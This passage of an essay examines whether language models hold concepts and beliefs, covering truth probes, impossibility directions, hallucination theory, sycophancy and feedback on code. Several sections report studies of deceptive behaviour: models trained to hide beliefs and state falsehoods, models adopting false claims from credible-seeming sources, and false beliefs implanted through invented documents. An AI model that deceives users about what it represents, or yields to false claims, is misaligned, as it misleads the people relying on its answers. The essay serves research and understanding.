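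Outside checks matter here because Anthropic was studying its own models. It published the paper alongside *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports replicating some of the findings on a model whose weights are public. Two neuroscientists, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, see a similarity to the brain in how many later computations use one representation. Whether a concept is stable does not depend on their theory of consciousness.

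### How much inconsistency a concept can survive

People are inconsistent too, but the studies contain little human data to compare with the models' self-contradictions. The closest is a set of judgments that Xu and colleagues used, in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. People disagreed so often that even an ideal prediction would have matched only about 68 per cent of their choices. Predictions from Llama 3 70B's activations matched 52 per cent, and guessing would match 33 per cent. Nobody infers from this that people lack concepts of everyday objects. However, these figures measure disagreement between people, not how often one person contradicts herself, and the task often has no correct answer, unlike deciding whether a poem is a haiku.

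Nouha Dziri, who studies language models at the Allen Institute for AI, describes a deeper difference between models and people. Her team found that GPT-4 and other models often couldn't answer questions about AI-generated text and images. She told Science News, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, that people have to understand something before they can write it correctly. That is usually true, but many native speakers of English use the subjunctive correctly and couldn't define it, roughly the reverse of what Mancoridis and colleagues found in models.

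A rate of self-contradiction also doesn't tell us whether a model has one concept or two. Suppose a model has a single concept of slant rhyme but makes a slip with probability $e$ when it writes an example, and again with probability $e$ when it judges one. If the slips are independent, the two answers clash whenever exactly one slip occurs:

$$P(\text{clash}) = 2e(1-e)$$

If the model slips one time in five, this comes to 0.32, which is GPT-4o's actual rate. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea, but a single, rather unreliable concept would explain the result equally well.

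The pattern of the errors is more informative. Someone who uses 5-8-5 when writing haikus and 5-7-5 when judging them will contradict herself in the same way every time, while random slips will appear in some attempts and not others. Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of their tests five times each, and on average 92 per cent of a test's repeats gave its most common result. If contradictions were random and happened in about a third of runs, we would expect around 74 per cent. This suggests that many of the contradictions are systematic. But the repeats used identical prompts and settings, which could make a model repeat the same slip, so varying the wording would be a better test.

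If a model uses a stable internal state in some tasks but not in others, philosophers who treat concepts as inner items can say that the model has the concept and sometimes fails to use it. Those who treat concepts as abilities will say that the model has a narrower ability than a person has. On the definition used here, a concept must let a thinker classify things, so even a stable state is not a concept if it plays no part in any classification.

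It would be too strict to require that one state govern every task involving a concept. Dehaene and Naccache point out that visual illusions affect what people see and report, but don't necessarily affect their movements. Someone may say that one of two equal discs is larger and still open her fingers to the same width to pick up either. We would still say she has a concept of size, even though she doesn't use it to guide her grip. By the same standard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 can have a concept of Spanish even though it doesn't rely on that concept to keep writing in Spanish.

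The world can refute a concept only if the relevant evidence affects the state behind the claim, as it did when the museum guide corrected Tom. A model could have a separate mechanism for breaking lines and still be open to correction about a country, provided that what it reads about the country affects the state it uses to answer questions about it. If it stored what it read in one pattern and answered from another, it could describe the evidence accurately and still give the wrong answer.

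## Whether models separate what is true from what is likely to be said

A network could use the same internal state whenever it writes about Canberra and still treat "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" only as sentences people write, one more often than the other. To be wrong about the capital, it would apparently have to treat one of the sentences as true. Pretraining somewhat encourages this, because careful writers mostly write true things. But tracking what careful writers say would lower the loss just as well. Researchers have been looking for an internal state that marks sentences as true since at least 2022. Their main difficulty is that the true sentences they can test are usually also widely accepted and conventionally worded.

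### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's activations how likely a sentence is to be true. Researchers label many sentences true or false and run them through the model. They record the activations at one layer for the last token or the one before it, because each token's activations depend only on the text up to that point. They then train the probe on these activations and the labels, without giving it the sentences themselves.

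Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a simple version:

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot (h - \mu)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations for one sentence, $\mu$ is the average list over the training sentences, and $w$ is a list of weights that the probe learns. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with an average of (1, 2) and weights of (1, −0.5). A sentence with activations (3, 1) differs from the average by (2, −1), which gives a total of 2.5 and a probability of 0.92. A sentence with activations (0, 3) has a total of −1.5 and a probability of 0.18. The weights also define a direction in the activations, which researchers call a truth direction.

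The 0.92 is the probe's estimate, and the model may not "believe" anything to that degree. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not his views, and he still buys shares based on his own mistaken predictions.

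A high score also doesn't show which property the probe has picked up. Topic is fairly easy to rule out by testing the probe on subjects missing from its training. Common opinion is much harder to rule out, because researchers need sentences whose truth they are sure of, and most informed people accept those. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties a probe could track and score nearly as well on such sentences, including being both true and written in the style of Wikipedia, and being either true or asserted in textbooks. One test set labels the claim that humans have five senses as true. Physiologists usually count more, so a probe that tracked common opinion would do better on that sentence than one that tracked the truth.

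### What happened when researchers added "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used sentences about six subjects, such as animals, companies and inventions, to train and test truth probes. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. The results were fairly impressive, but very few of the sentences contained "not".

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30B, an early model from Meta. The probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time on scientific facts, but only 37 to 41 per cent of the time on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than chance. Adding the original scientific facts and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60 per cent. The probes had evidently learned something that correlates with truth only in sentences without "not".

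Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, from 2022, takes a sentence and its denial and trains a probe to give them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that add up to 1 and are far apart. The probe's loss for each pair is

$$L = (1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

Giving a sentence and its negation probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 produces a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 produce 0.0001, whichever sentence is true. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to simple sentences and their negations, the loss was close to zero but the accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. The probe had learned to detect the word "not". At the last layer, it gave an average of 0.97 to sentences without the word and 0.04 to sentences with it.

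Better data might fix that failure, but coherence alone cannot identify truth, because the probability that a claim is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also add up to 1.

In *Truth is universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered a remedy. They found one direction in a model's activations that separates true from false sentences whatever the wording, and another that reverses when a sentence contains "not". A probe trained only on sentences without "not" can confuse the two directions. The classifier they built distinguished simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy.

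### What later tests found

Poulis and colleagues probed every layer of four models, and their main results concern Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranked every pair backwards.

Probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes scored close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, and did well only from the middle layers onwards. At layer 7, the direction that reverses when a sentence contains "not" accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation in the activations, and the general direction for about 10 per cent. The two were roughly equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and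 colleagues had studied, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more of the variation.

A natural reading is that the early layers represent whether "Paris" and "France" go together, and that the network takes account of "not" later. A probe on the early layers would then classify "Paris is not in France" as true, because the two names go together, and "Paris is not in Australia" as false. If so, the early layers represent something close to what people are likely to say, and the middle layers represent something closer to what is true.

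More capable models seem to handle negation better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on ordinary sentences about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes scored above 0.5, the level expected from guessing, on none of the topics with Llama 2 7B, on four with Llama 3.1 8B, and on all six with the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B. Since a score above 0.5 only shows that a probe did better than guessing, the probes may not have been reliable even on the 70B model.

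Probes have more trouble with harder sentences. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." To judge this one, the network has to locate each city and keep count. Probes could read the truth of such sentences, and of sums, only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts worked poorly on tasks with several steps. Asking the model to judge whether the sentence was correct also changed the truth direction, and could help a probe generalise to other simple facts.

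*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) goes further, arguing that different tasks use nearly unrelated directions. Its threshold weakens the claim a little, because the paper counts two directions as nearly orthogonal (at right angles) if their cosine is below 0.5, which means any angle over 60 degrees. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions almost always have a cosine close to 0, so a cosine of 0.4 would be a considerable resemblance. The finding that most probes failed to transfer between tasks doesn't depend on this threshold.

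*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) changed the form of statements and found that their truth became harder to read from the model's activations as the wording became less familiar. This result fits the sceptic's account better than the results on negation do. If truth can be read mainly from sentences that resemble the training text, what the network marks as true still depends partly on how people usually phrase things.

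### Four standards for a belief

In Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the same two philosophers who had criticised the early probes set out what a better one would have to find. They propose four standards, all of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Here is how the truth directions in Llama 3.1 8B measure up:

| Standard | What it requires | Result for Llama 3.1 8B |
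|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about claims the model should know | Almost perfect on simple sentences about cities |
| Coherence | It fits together across denials, combinations and rewordings | Denials come out backwards in early layers and right from the middle layers |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | Weak, since counting and arithmetic need later layers and other directions |
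| Use | The model relies on it to decide what to output | Comparing probes cannot show this |

The nephew's forecasts fail the last standard, which is use, because his uncle never acts on them. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested whether language models meet this standard. They asked models whether statements were true or false, and edited the activations for true statements to resemble those for false ones. The edits could make a model treat a true statement as false, and similar edits in the other direction could make it treat a false statement as true.

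This shows that the model uses the state when someone asks it about truth, but a belief should also guide the model's other answers, such as its advice. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing a model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and then asking the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, the state guides its advice too.

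They require accuracy rather than reasonableness, although they admit reasonableness may be more appealing philosophically. A model trained only on the astronomy of the 1870s could reasonably have believed in the planet Vulcan. But reasonableness is hard to test, and they think true beliefs do more to explain a model's success. They plan to find a state that is right about obvious matters and then use it to look for systematic errors elsewhere. A state could meet all four standards and still mark a particular false claim as true, and this would be a good candidate for a belief that reality could refute.

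### Unlikely, impossible and nonsensical events

Truth and common opinion are hard to distinguish because they usually agree. It is easier to separate what is possible from what people are likely to write. A sentence about a fish being in court and a sentence about a fish testifying would both be rare, but only the second describes something impossible.

A model's output probabilities are a poor way to separate what is true from what is likely to be said. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) compared "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is odd but possible, with the same sentence ending in "brake", which is impossible. Under some conditions, all the models they tested did worse than chance, giving higher probabilities to the impossible sentences because their last words were related to earlier ones, as "brake" is to "car".

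In *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025, presented at ICLR in April 2026), Lepori, Hu and colleagues looked at the activations instead. They used sentences describing events that were probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) or inconceivable (with yesterday). An earlier estimate found that the four kinds of sentence occur about equally often in text, so frequency alone should not separate them.

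To find a direction for two groups, say improbable and impossible, the team took pairs of sentences that differed only in the relevant words. They subtracted the activations for one sentence in each pair from those for the other, always in the same order, and averaged the differences:

$$\bar v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(h_i^{\text{improbable}} - h_i^{\text{impossible}}\bigr)$$

For a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along $\bar v$. They tested the directions on three other sets of sentences. These included events that biology rules out, such as being born with two wings, and pairs that contain the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher".

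In models with at least two billion weights, the directions were at least as accurate as sentence probability on every distinction in the new sets. Improbable and impossible events were the hardest pair to tell apart because they are the closest, but accuracy was still about 85 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing, according to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026). Smaller models did worse. As models grew, and as training went on, the directions for nonsense appeared first and the one separating improbable from impossible, a distinction young children also struggle with, appeared last.

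Lepori and colleagues then tried to predict how people sort such events. For Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, they fitted one formula to three of the directions and another to sentence probability, leaving out each event before predicting the answers for it. A few of the results show the difference:

| Someone is about to... | People who called it possible | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
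|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

This is the clearest evidence in this area that a network contains more than its output probabilities show. Michael Lepori told Brown University that models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". But the row about five days without sleep is a reason for caution. Randy Gardner, a Californian teenager, stayed awake for eleven days in 1964, so five days is possible, and nearly half the people were wrong. A formula fitted to people's answers should reproduce their doubts, so its agreement with them can't show whether the directions track what can happen or what people think can happen.

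Preliminary evidence suggests that the directions affect output. When the team steered Gemma 2 2B towards the impossible, it completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "new song" and "snake". The unsteered model assigned lower probabilities to the steered completions, and these fell in the expected order from improbable to inconceivable. However, that order might also appear if stronger disturbances simply made the text worse, and some of the completions were only fragments.

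These distinctions differ from the one between true and false, since "Paris is in Germany" is false but describes something possible. In August 2026 an independent researcher directly compared falsehood with impossibility in Gemma 3 4B, another small Google model. The main set covered 15 topics, each with a truth, an ordinary falsehood, an improbable claim, a nonsensical claim and a claim that could not possibly be true. For whales, the ordinary falsehood might be "Whales live in deserts" and the impossible claim might be "Some whales are not whales."

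When asked to classify the statements, the model labeled 12 of the 15 ordinary falsehoods as contradictions. Its activations separated impossible statements from ordinary falsehoods much better. A truth probe scored 0.93 at telling impossible statements from true ones, where 0.5 is chance, but 0.20 at telling impossible statements from ordinary falsehoods. A separate impossibility probe scored 1.00 on the second task when tested on topics absent from its training. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, and the impossibility direction partly overlapped with one for nonsense.

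This bears on the sceptic's claim because "Some whales are not whales" contradicts itself, whereas refuting "Whales live in deserts" requires facts about the world. The network's activations distinguish these two kinds of sentence even though its answers do not. But the study covers only 15 topics and one model, and it did not test the effect of changing the activations. Its author declines to call the structure a concept without further tests.

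### Attributing beliefs to the whole system

A single truth direction may be too much to expect of a network, and perhaps of a brain. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes explaining AI systems through their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that Canberra is Australia's capital or having the goal of naming it. He draws on what Davidson and David Lewis called radical interpretation. An interpreter starts without knowing what a creature believes or means, and looks for the beliefs, goals and meanings that together make the best sense of everything it does. For an AI system, the interpreter can use its internal workings as well as its behaviour.

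On this approach, a system has a belief about Canberra if attributing the belief makes good sense of the system as a whole, even if the belief has no vector of its own. Davidson also thought that an interpreter must begin with charity, assuming that the creature is right about most things. If someone in a room full of chairs seems to say that there are none, we should first suspect our translation.

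In *Language Without Propositions*, Mácha objects that Chalmers plays down how common hallucination is. Charitable interpretation works for people because their beliefs are mostly true, and a system that states made-up facts as confidently as real ones is a poor candidate for it. Mácha also argues that the middle-layer structures where Chalmers looks for propositions are unstable, because later edits to a model disturb them. He would rather build models that represent each basic proposition in the vectors from the start.

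The objection is strong for some subjects and weak for others. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the principle of charity requires a speaker to be right only about plain matters, such as whether it is raining, and not about monetary policy. Current models are rarely wrong about the capital of France. But an interpreter may find no belief to attribute to a model about a stranger's birthday. When Adam Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates, which no single false belief explains.

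### Where false answers come from

Mácha holds that models fabricate facts because they cannot represent truth. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues give a rival explanation that doesn't depend on how a model represents anything. They show that a base model will produce false statements even if its training corpus contains only true ones.

They compare generating an answer with an easier task, which is judging whether a given answer is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the corpus and half are random falsehoods. We sort them by whether the model gives each one more than a certain probability. If a falsehood passes, the model gives it appreciable probability and will sometimes produce it. If a truth fails, the probability it should have had has gone elsewhere. Roughly, this gives

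$$\text{generation errors} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{sorting errors} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

where $|V|$ is the number of valid answers, $|E|$ is the number of false ones, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small. A birthday has one valid date and 364 false ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.003. If the sorting goes wrong 10 per cent of the time and $\delta$ is negligible, at least 19.7 per cent of the generated birthdays will be wrong.

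Birthdays are hard for a model to get right because they follow no pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in a corpus appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how much the corpus is missing altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Capitals of countries appear thousands of times, so this source of error hardly affects them.

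A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know", and post-training could teach it to. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most of the influential benchmarks they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A random guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than honesty earns. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

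$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model that is 60 per cent sure has an expected score of −0.6 if it answers and would do better to abstain.

The theorem about base models is more secure than the claim about grading, which concerns how developers respond to incentives, but together they weaken Mácha's objection. Someone who understands propositions would also guess at strangers' birthdays, and get most of them wrong, on an exam that gave no marks for blank answers. Frequent fabrication therefore doesn't show that a model cannot represent truth, because the model may only lack the fact and have learned to answer anyway.

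The forum post *Abstention geometry* reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to decline to answer. The evidence is slight and comes from one model, but it is what we would expect if training had taught a model to guess despite information it already had.

### Stating a falsehood while encoding the truth

A model's internal states can also differ from its answers on questions of fact. Poulis and colleagues cite 2023 work in which the results from probes of those states sometimes conflicted with the model's answers, and were often better calibrated when the answer was uncertain.

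Models that have learned to say what they do not believe are the hardest cases to study. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 models with hidden beliefs, which he verified by reading the reasoning the models wrote before answering. He then tested four lie detectors: a language model that judged this written reasoning, one detector based on output probabilities, and two based on probes. On models told to lie in the prompt, all four worked better as the models became more capable. On the 13 trained models, the detectors based on probes and output probabilities did much worse. The judge of written reasoning still scored 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5, but Cooney had picked beliefs that showed up in the reasoning, which gave it an advantage. He concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

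Suppose an assistant answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, while a state in its middle layers that meets the four standards reasonably well marks Canberra as the capital. If a user has asked it to play a character who is bad at geography, nobody is mistaken. If its training taught it to deceive, the assistant is still not mistaken, though the user may come to believe its answer.

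A harder case to classify is when someone sincerely asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Sydney" because the word is so common after "Australia" that later layers raise its probability. This looks like a slip of the tongue. The sentence is false, and the assistant has failed at its job of answering truthfully, but the internal state that represents the capital is correct. We could call the later layers mistaken about the capital only if their function is to represent it, and their function may be only to choose a word.

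The case is different when an assistant invents a person's birthday. If no internal state represents a particular date as the birthday, nothing in the network misrepresents it, even though the answer is wrong. The assistant's confident tone may still misrepresent how much information it has.

The model is mistaken about Australia in the fullest sense if the state that guides its other answers also marks Sydney as the capital. Researchers have seldom looked for such cases, because they test probes mainly on sentences that models should get right. The medical errors that Mancoridis and Hitzig found in the more consistent models would be a good place to start. If a truth direction marked one of those errors as true, and reversing that direction changed the model's advice to patients, the model would have a false belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards.

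Even then, we would need to know that the direction tracks truth. If it tracks what most people believe, then marking "humans use only 10 per cent of their brains" as true is no mistake, since many people do believe it. Researchers could settle this with popular myths that informed opinion rejects, because a direction that tracked popular opinion would mark them as true. Distinguishing truth from what experts agree on is much harder, since the experts also supply the labels. Researchers would need claims that experts once accepted and later found to be false, and a network trained only on text written before they found out.

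## What happens when evidence contradicts the model

If a network were trained only on the astronomy of the 1870s, its training data would include a good deal about Vulcan, a planet that turned out not to exist. Evidence against Vulcan could reach the network in three ways. Someone could paste Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit into the prompt, developers could train the network further on twentieth-century astronomy, or engineers could connect it to a telescope and feed it the observations.

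| Route | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| New text in the context | The activations, and so the next-token distribution | As long as the text stays in the prompt |
| Further training | The weights | Until someone trains the network again |
| Results from tools | The activations, because the result enters the prompt as text | As long as the result stays in the prompt, unless developers also train on it |

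After any of these, the network might stop writing that Vulcan exists. That could be a revision or only a change in output, just as Tom might have stopped calling whales fish because his friends laughed. If it is a revision, it should depend on how good the evidence is, and it should also change other answers that relied on the old one. For example, the network should stop giving a date for Vulcan's next passage across the Sun.

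### New text in the context

A model that changes a wrong answer after reading a document with the right one may only be copying the document. Researchers can test this by also giving it documents with wrong answers to questions it already answers correctly. Suppose they try 100 questions of each kind, and the model switches to the document's answer in 80 cases when that answer is right and in 78 when it is wrong. The model was then adopting whatever the document contained.

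| | Switches after a true document | Switches after a false document | Right answers out of 200 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 of 100 | 78 of 100 | 102 |
| Model B | 80 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 165 |

Both models started with 100 right answers. Model A corrected 80 mistakes but made 78 new ones, so it ended with 102 right answers. An experiment that used only true documents could not have revealed the difference between Model A and Model B. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "rational updating", in which a model corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence, and "unsupported yielding", in which it gives up a right answer because a user objects without offering anything new.

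The comparison is fair only if a careful reader could tell the true documents from the false ones. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that we should judge a change of answer by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the new answer is right. Someone who believes a misprint in a good encyclopaedia has reasoned well but ended up with a false belief. The false documents therefore need some detectable weakness, such as a poor source, missing evidence or a conflict with other information the model has.

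Shapira and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that the models had already answered correctly, added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. They also followed it more often when the prompt gave the source a better record of accuracy. When the user and an outside source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer tended to choose the one from the source that looked more trustworthy.

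So the apparent strength of the evidence affects the answer, as it should in a revision. The models also deferred to the user about as often when they were told that only a private grader would see the answer, which makes it less likely that they were simply trying to please the user.

In another comparison, half the added claims were true and corrected a mistake, and half were false. Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of the answers that users suggested and 27 per cent of those from credible sources. Sonnet 5 adopted 78 and 98 per cent. If the two halves count equally, Sonnet 5 adopted at least 96 per cent of the false claims from credible sources, even if it adopted all the true ones. That is very close to Model A. Opus 5's 27 per cent is harder to interpret, because it could have adopted 54 per cent of the true claims and none of the false ones, or the other way round.

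Both kinds of claim came with credible sources, so the model could only tell them apart using its prior knowledge. In Sonnet 5, the source outweighed that knowledge nearly every time.

It seems difficult to make models defer less to users without also making them less responsive to reliable corrections. Instructing models not to defer to users made them less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When Shapira and colleagues set to zero a tiny set of weights that supported deference in open models, those models also responded less to reliable corrections.

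A model may also fail to challenge a statement that it can identify as false. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models often accept a false statement when a user includes it in a request for information, although they can identify it as false when asked to check it. When they do object, they mix the objection with agreement, so a reader may miss it. They object less when the user attributes the statement to a textbook rather than a friend.

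More encouragingly, there is evidence that models keep track of where their answers come from. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), models read that the capital of France is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then removed the document or replaced it with an irrelevant fact, but kept the activations already computed for the question and answer. Neither change affected what any of the four open models tested reported about the source of its answer, even though the models could quote the replacement document. The report evidently relies on a trace left when the model answered, rather than on a new comparison with the text. Revision needs such a trace, because someone who learns that a document was forged has to know which of her beliefs came from it.

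### Training on false documents

A correction in the prompt disappears when a new conversation starts, unless the software copies it in again. Further training lasts longer. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, wanted to know whether it also goes deeper, and compared three ways of getting a model to accept a falsehood, such as that cakes bake best at 450 °F instead of 350 °F:

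- persuasive instructions in the prompt;
- direct editing, which alters the weights so that a particular subject leads to a different fact;
- training on about 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the falsehood as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

They tried 24 falsehoods on Llama 3.3 70B and looked for effects on related tasks. For the falsehood about cakes, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The budget depends on the baking temperature because hotter ovens wear out sooner.

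Direct editing did poorly, often changing one consequence of a fact but not the others. The edit to Namibia's capital that Mácha cites had the opposite fault, since it also changed Russia's. Prompting and document training both affected the related tasks, but their results differed when someone challenged the falsehood. The team told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. The team also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the falsehood for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the falsehood, while the models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes defended it with supporting details from the invented documents. In a separate test on Qwen3 32B, letting the model reason for longer made almost no difference.

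Plausibility mattered greatly. A model trained on the false law that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, used that law to solve physics problems. It could still identify the law as false when asked to criticise a passage containing it.

Slocum and colleagues also applied truth probes. After document training, the probes classified most of the falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from truths in a smaller model, still picked out most of the falsehoods but failed on the most plausible ones, such as false reports of recent events. It may have detected something other than disbelief, since the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

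These models come close to having a false belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. The falsehood affects their advice, code and estimates, and a probe for truth classifies it as true. Slocum and colleagues did not test whether altering the probe's direction also changes the advice, so the link between that direction and the advice remains unproven. Still, a model that defends 450 °F in an argument and designs an oven around it seems to hold something that a correctly baked cake could refute.

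However, the training was not a revision in response to evidence. Nothing about cakes conflicted with the old answer, and the weights changed only because the training documents did. The resistance to blatant falsehoods suggests that the rest of a model's knowledge can make it resist a new claim, but this only checks whether the claim fits that knowledge, without testing it on real cakes. After training, good arguments in the conversation also rarely persuaded the models.

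### When a program fails its test

Shanahan was more willing to speak of beliefs when a system could check its words against something outside itself. Coding systems now do this routinely. Suppose a model writes a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. A test runs the function on 1900, which was not a leap year, and the software puts the failure message into the prompt. The model could add an exception for 1900, or it could add the actual rule that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. Both programs pass the test, but only the second gives the right answer for 2100. Adding the rule is what we would expect if the model had revised its concept of a leap year rather than just changed its output.

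Small models sometimes repeat an output even after evidence that it was wrong. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six of them as agents, systems that carry out tasks by sending commands, or "calls", to other software. After a call failed, the models were more likely than before to write exactly the same call. Its log-probability rose by an average of 17.38 nats, which multiplies the probability by about 35 million, although it started extremely low. When the models always chose the most likely token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19 per cent of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the models' tendency to copy the call because it appeared in the transcript. They could sometimes use the error message, but the tendency to copy outweighed it.

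This may help explain why models in *VerifiAgent* (2025) did better when they used feedback to write a new solution than when they used it to edit the old one.

Any measure of correction also needs a control, because a second attempt can succeed without help. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed the problem with a flawed response in 89 per cent of cases when it saw a user's feedback and in 70 per cent when it did not. A small model did so in 53 per cent of cases with the feedback and 26 per cent without it. *FMC* (2025) applied the same control to models translating competition problems into a formal language that a proof checker can read. Four second attempts succeeded with the checker's error messages, and three succeeded without them. Feedback on whether the translation preserved the problem's meaning helped much more.

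Precise feedback can improve a model's answers in mathematics. *MathConstruct* (2025) asks models to construct mathematical objects with given properties, which a program can then check. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 60.54 per cent of the problems when feedback covered only formatting errors, and 66.94 per cent when a correct checker also described its mistakes.

The most thorough study of this kind is *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), although its feedback came from another model, GPT-4.1 mini, which had access to the answers, and not from a program. The models being tested had up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the error, with the final answer masked. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the best models still ended 15 to 25 per cent below what they could have reached by using all the feedback. On hard science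 questions the gap was 3 to 8 per cent. In multiple-choice tests, models often returned to the same one or two options after being told those were wrong, even though trying each option in turn would have led to the right one.

The models still used the content of the feedback as well as trying again. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3 per cent of the AIME problems when given explanations, 26.7 points more than when told only that its answers were wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that neither overconfidence nor familiarity with the subject explained the remaining resistance to feedback. Their strongest solver was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, so the size of the gap today is uncertain.

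Tools can be wrong too. Shapira and colleagues found that, among the sources they tried, a false answer was particularly persuasive when presented as the official result of a lookup tool. A fair test of correction would therefore include some broken tools, just as a test of reading should include some false documents. A system that rewrites a sound program whenever a faulty test reports an error behaves like Model A.

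### Training on checked outcomes

Developers can also use the results of checks to change the weights. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, describes systems that run a model's code and treat the results of its tests as a reward signal. In a simple version of this training, the model writes several programs for the same task, and each earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it does not. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average:

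$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

If two of eight programs pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing program has a value of 0.75 and each failing one has a value of −0.25. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the passing programs more likely and those in the failing programs less likely, in proportion to these values. If all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

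Unlike the prediction loss, this reward does not depend on how often people have written something. If every textbook in the corpus left out the rule about century years, pretraining would favour the faulty program, but the program would still fail a test with the year 1900. The model can therefore be corrected by how computers and calendars actually work, and the correction lasts into later conversations.

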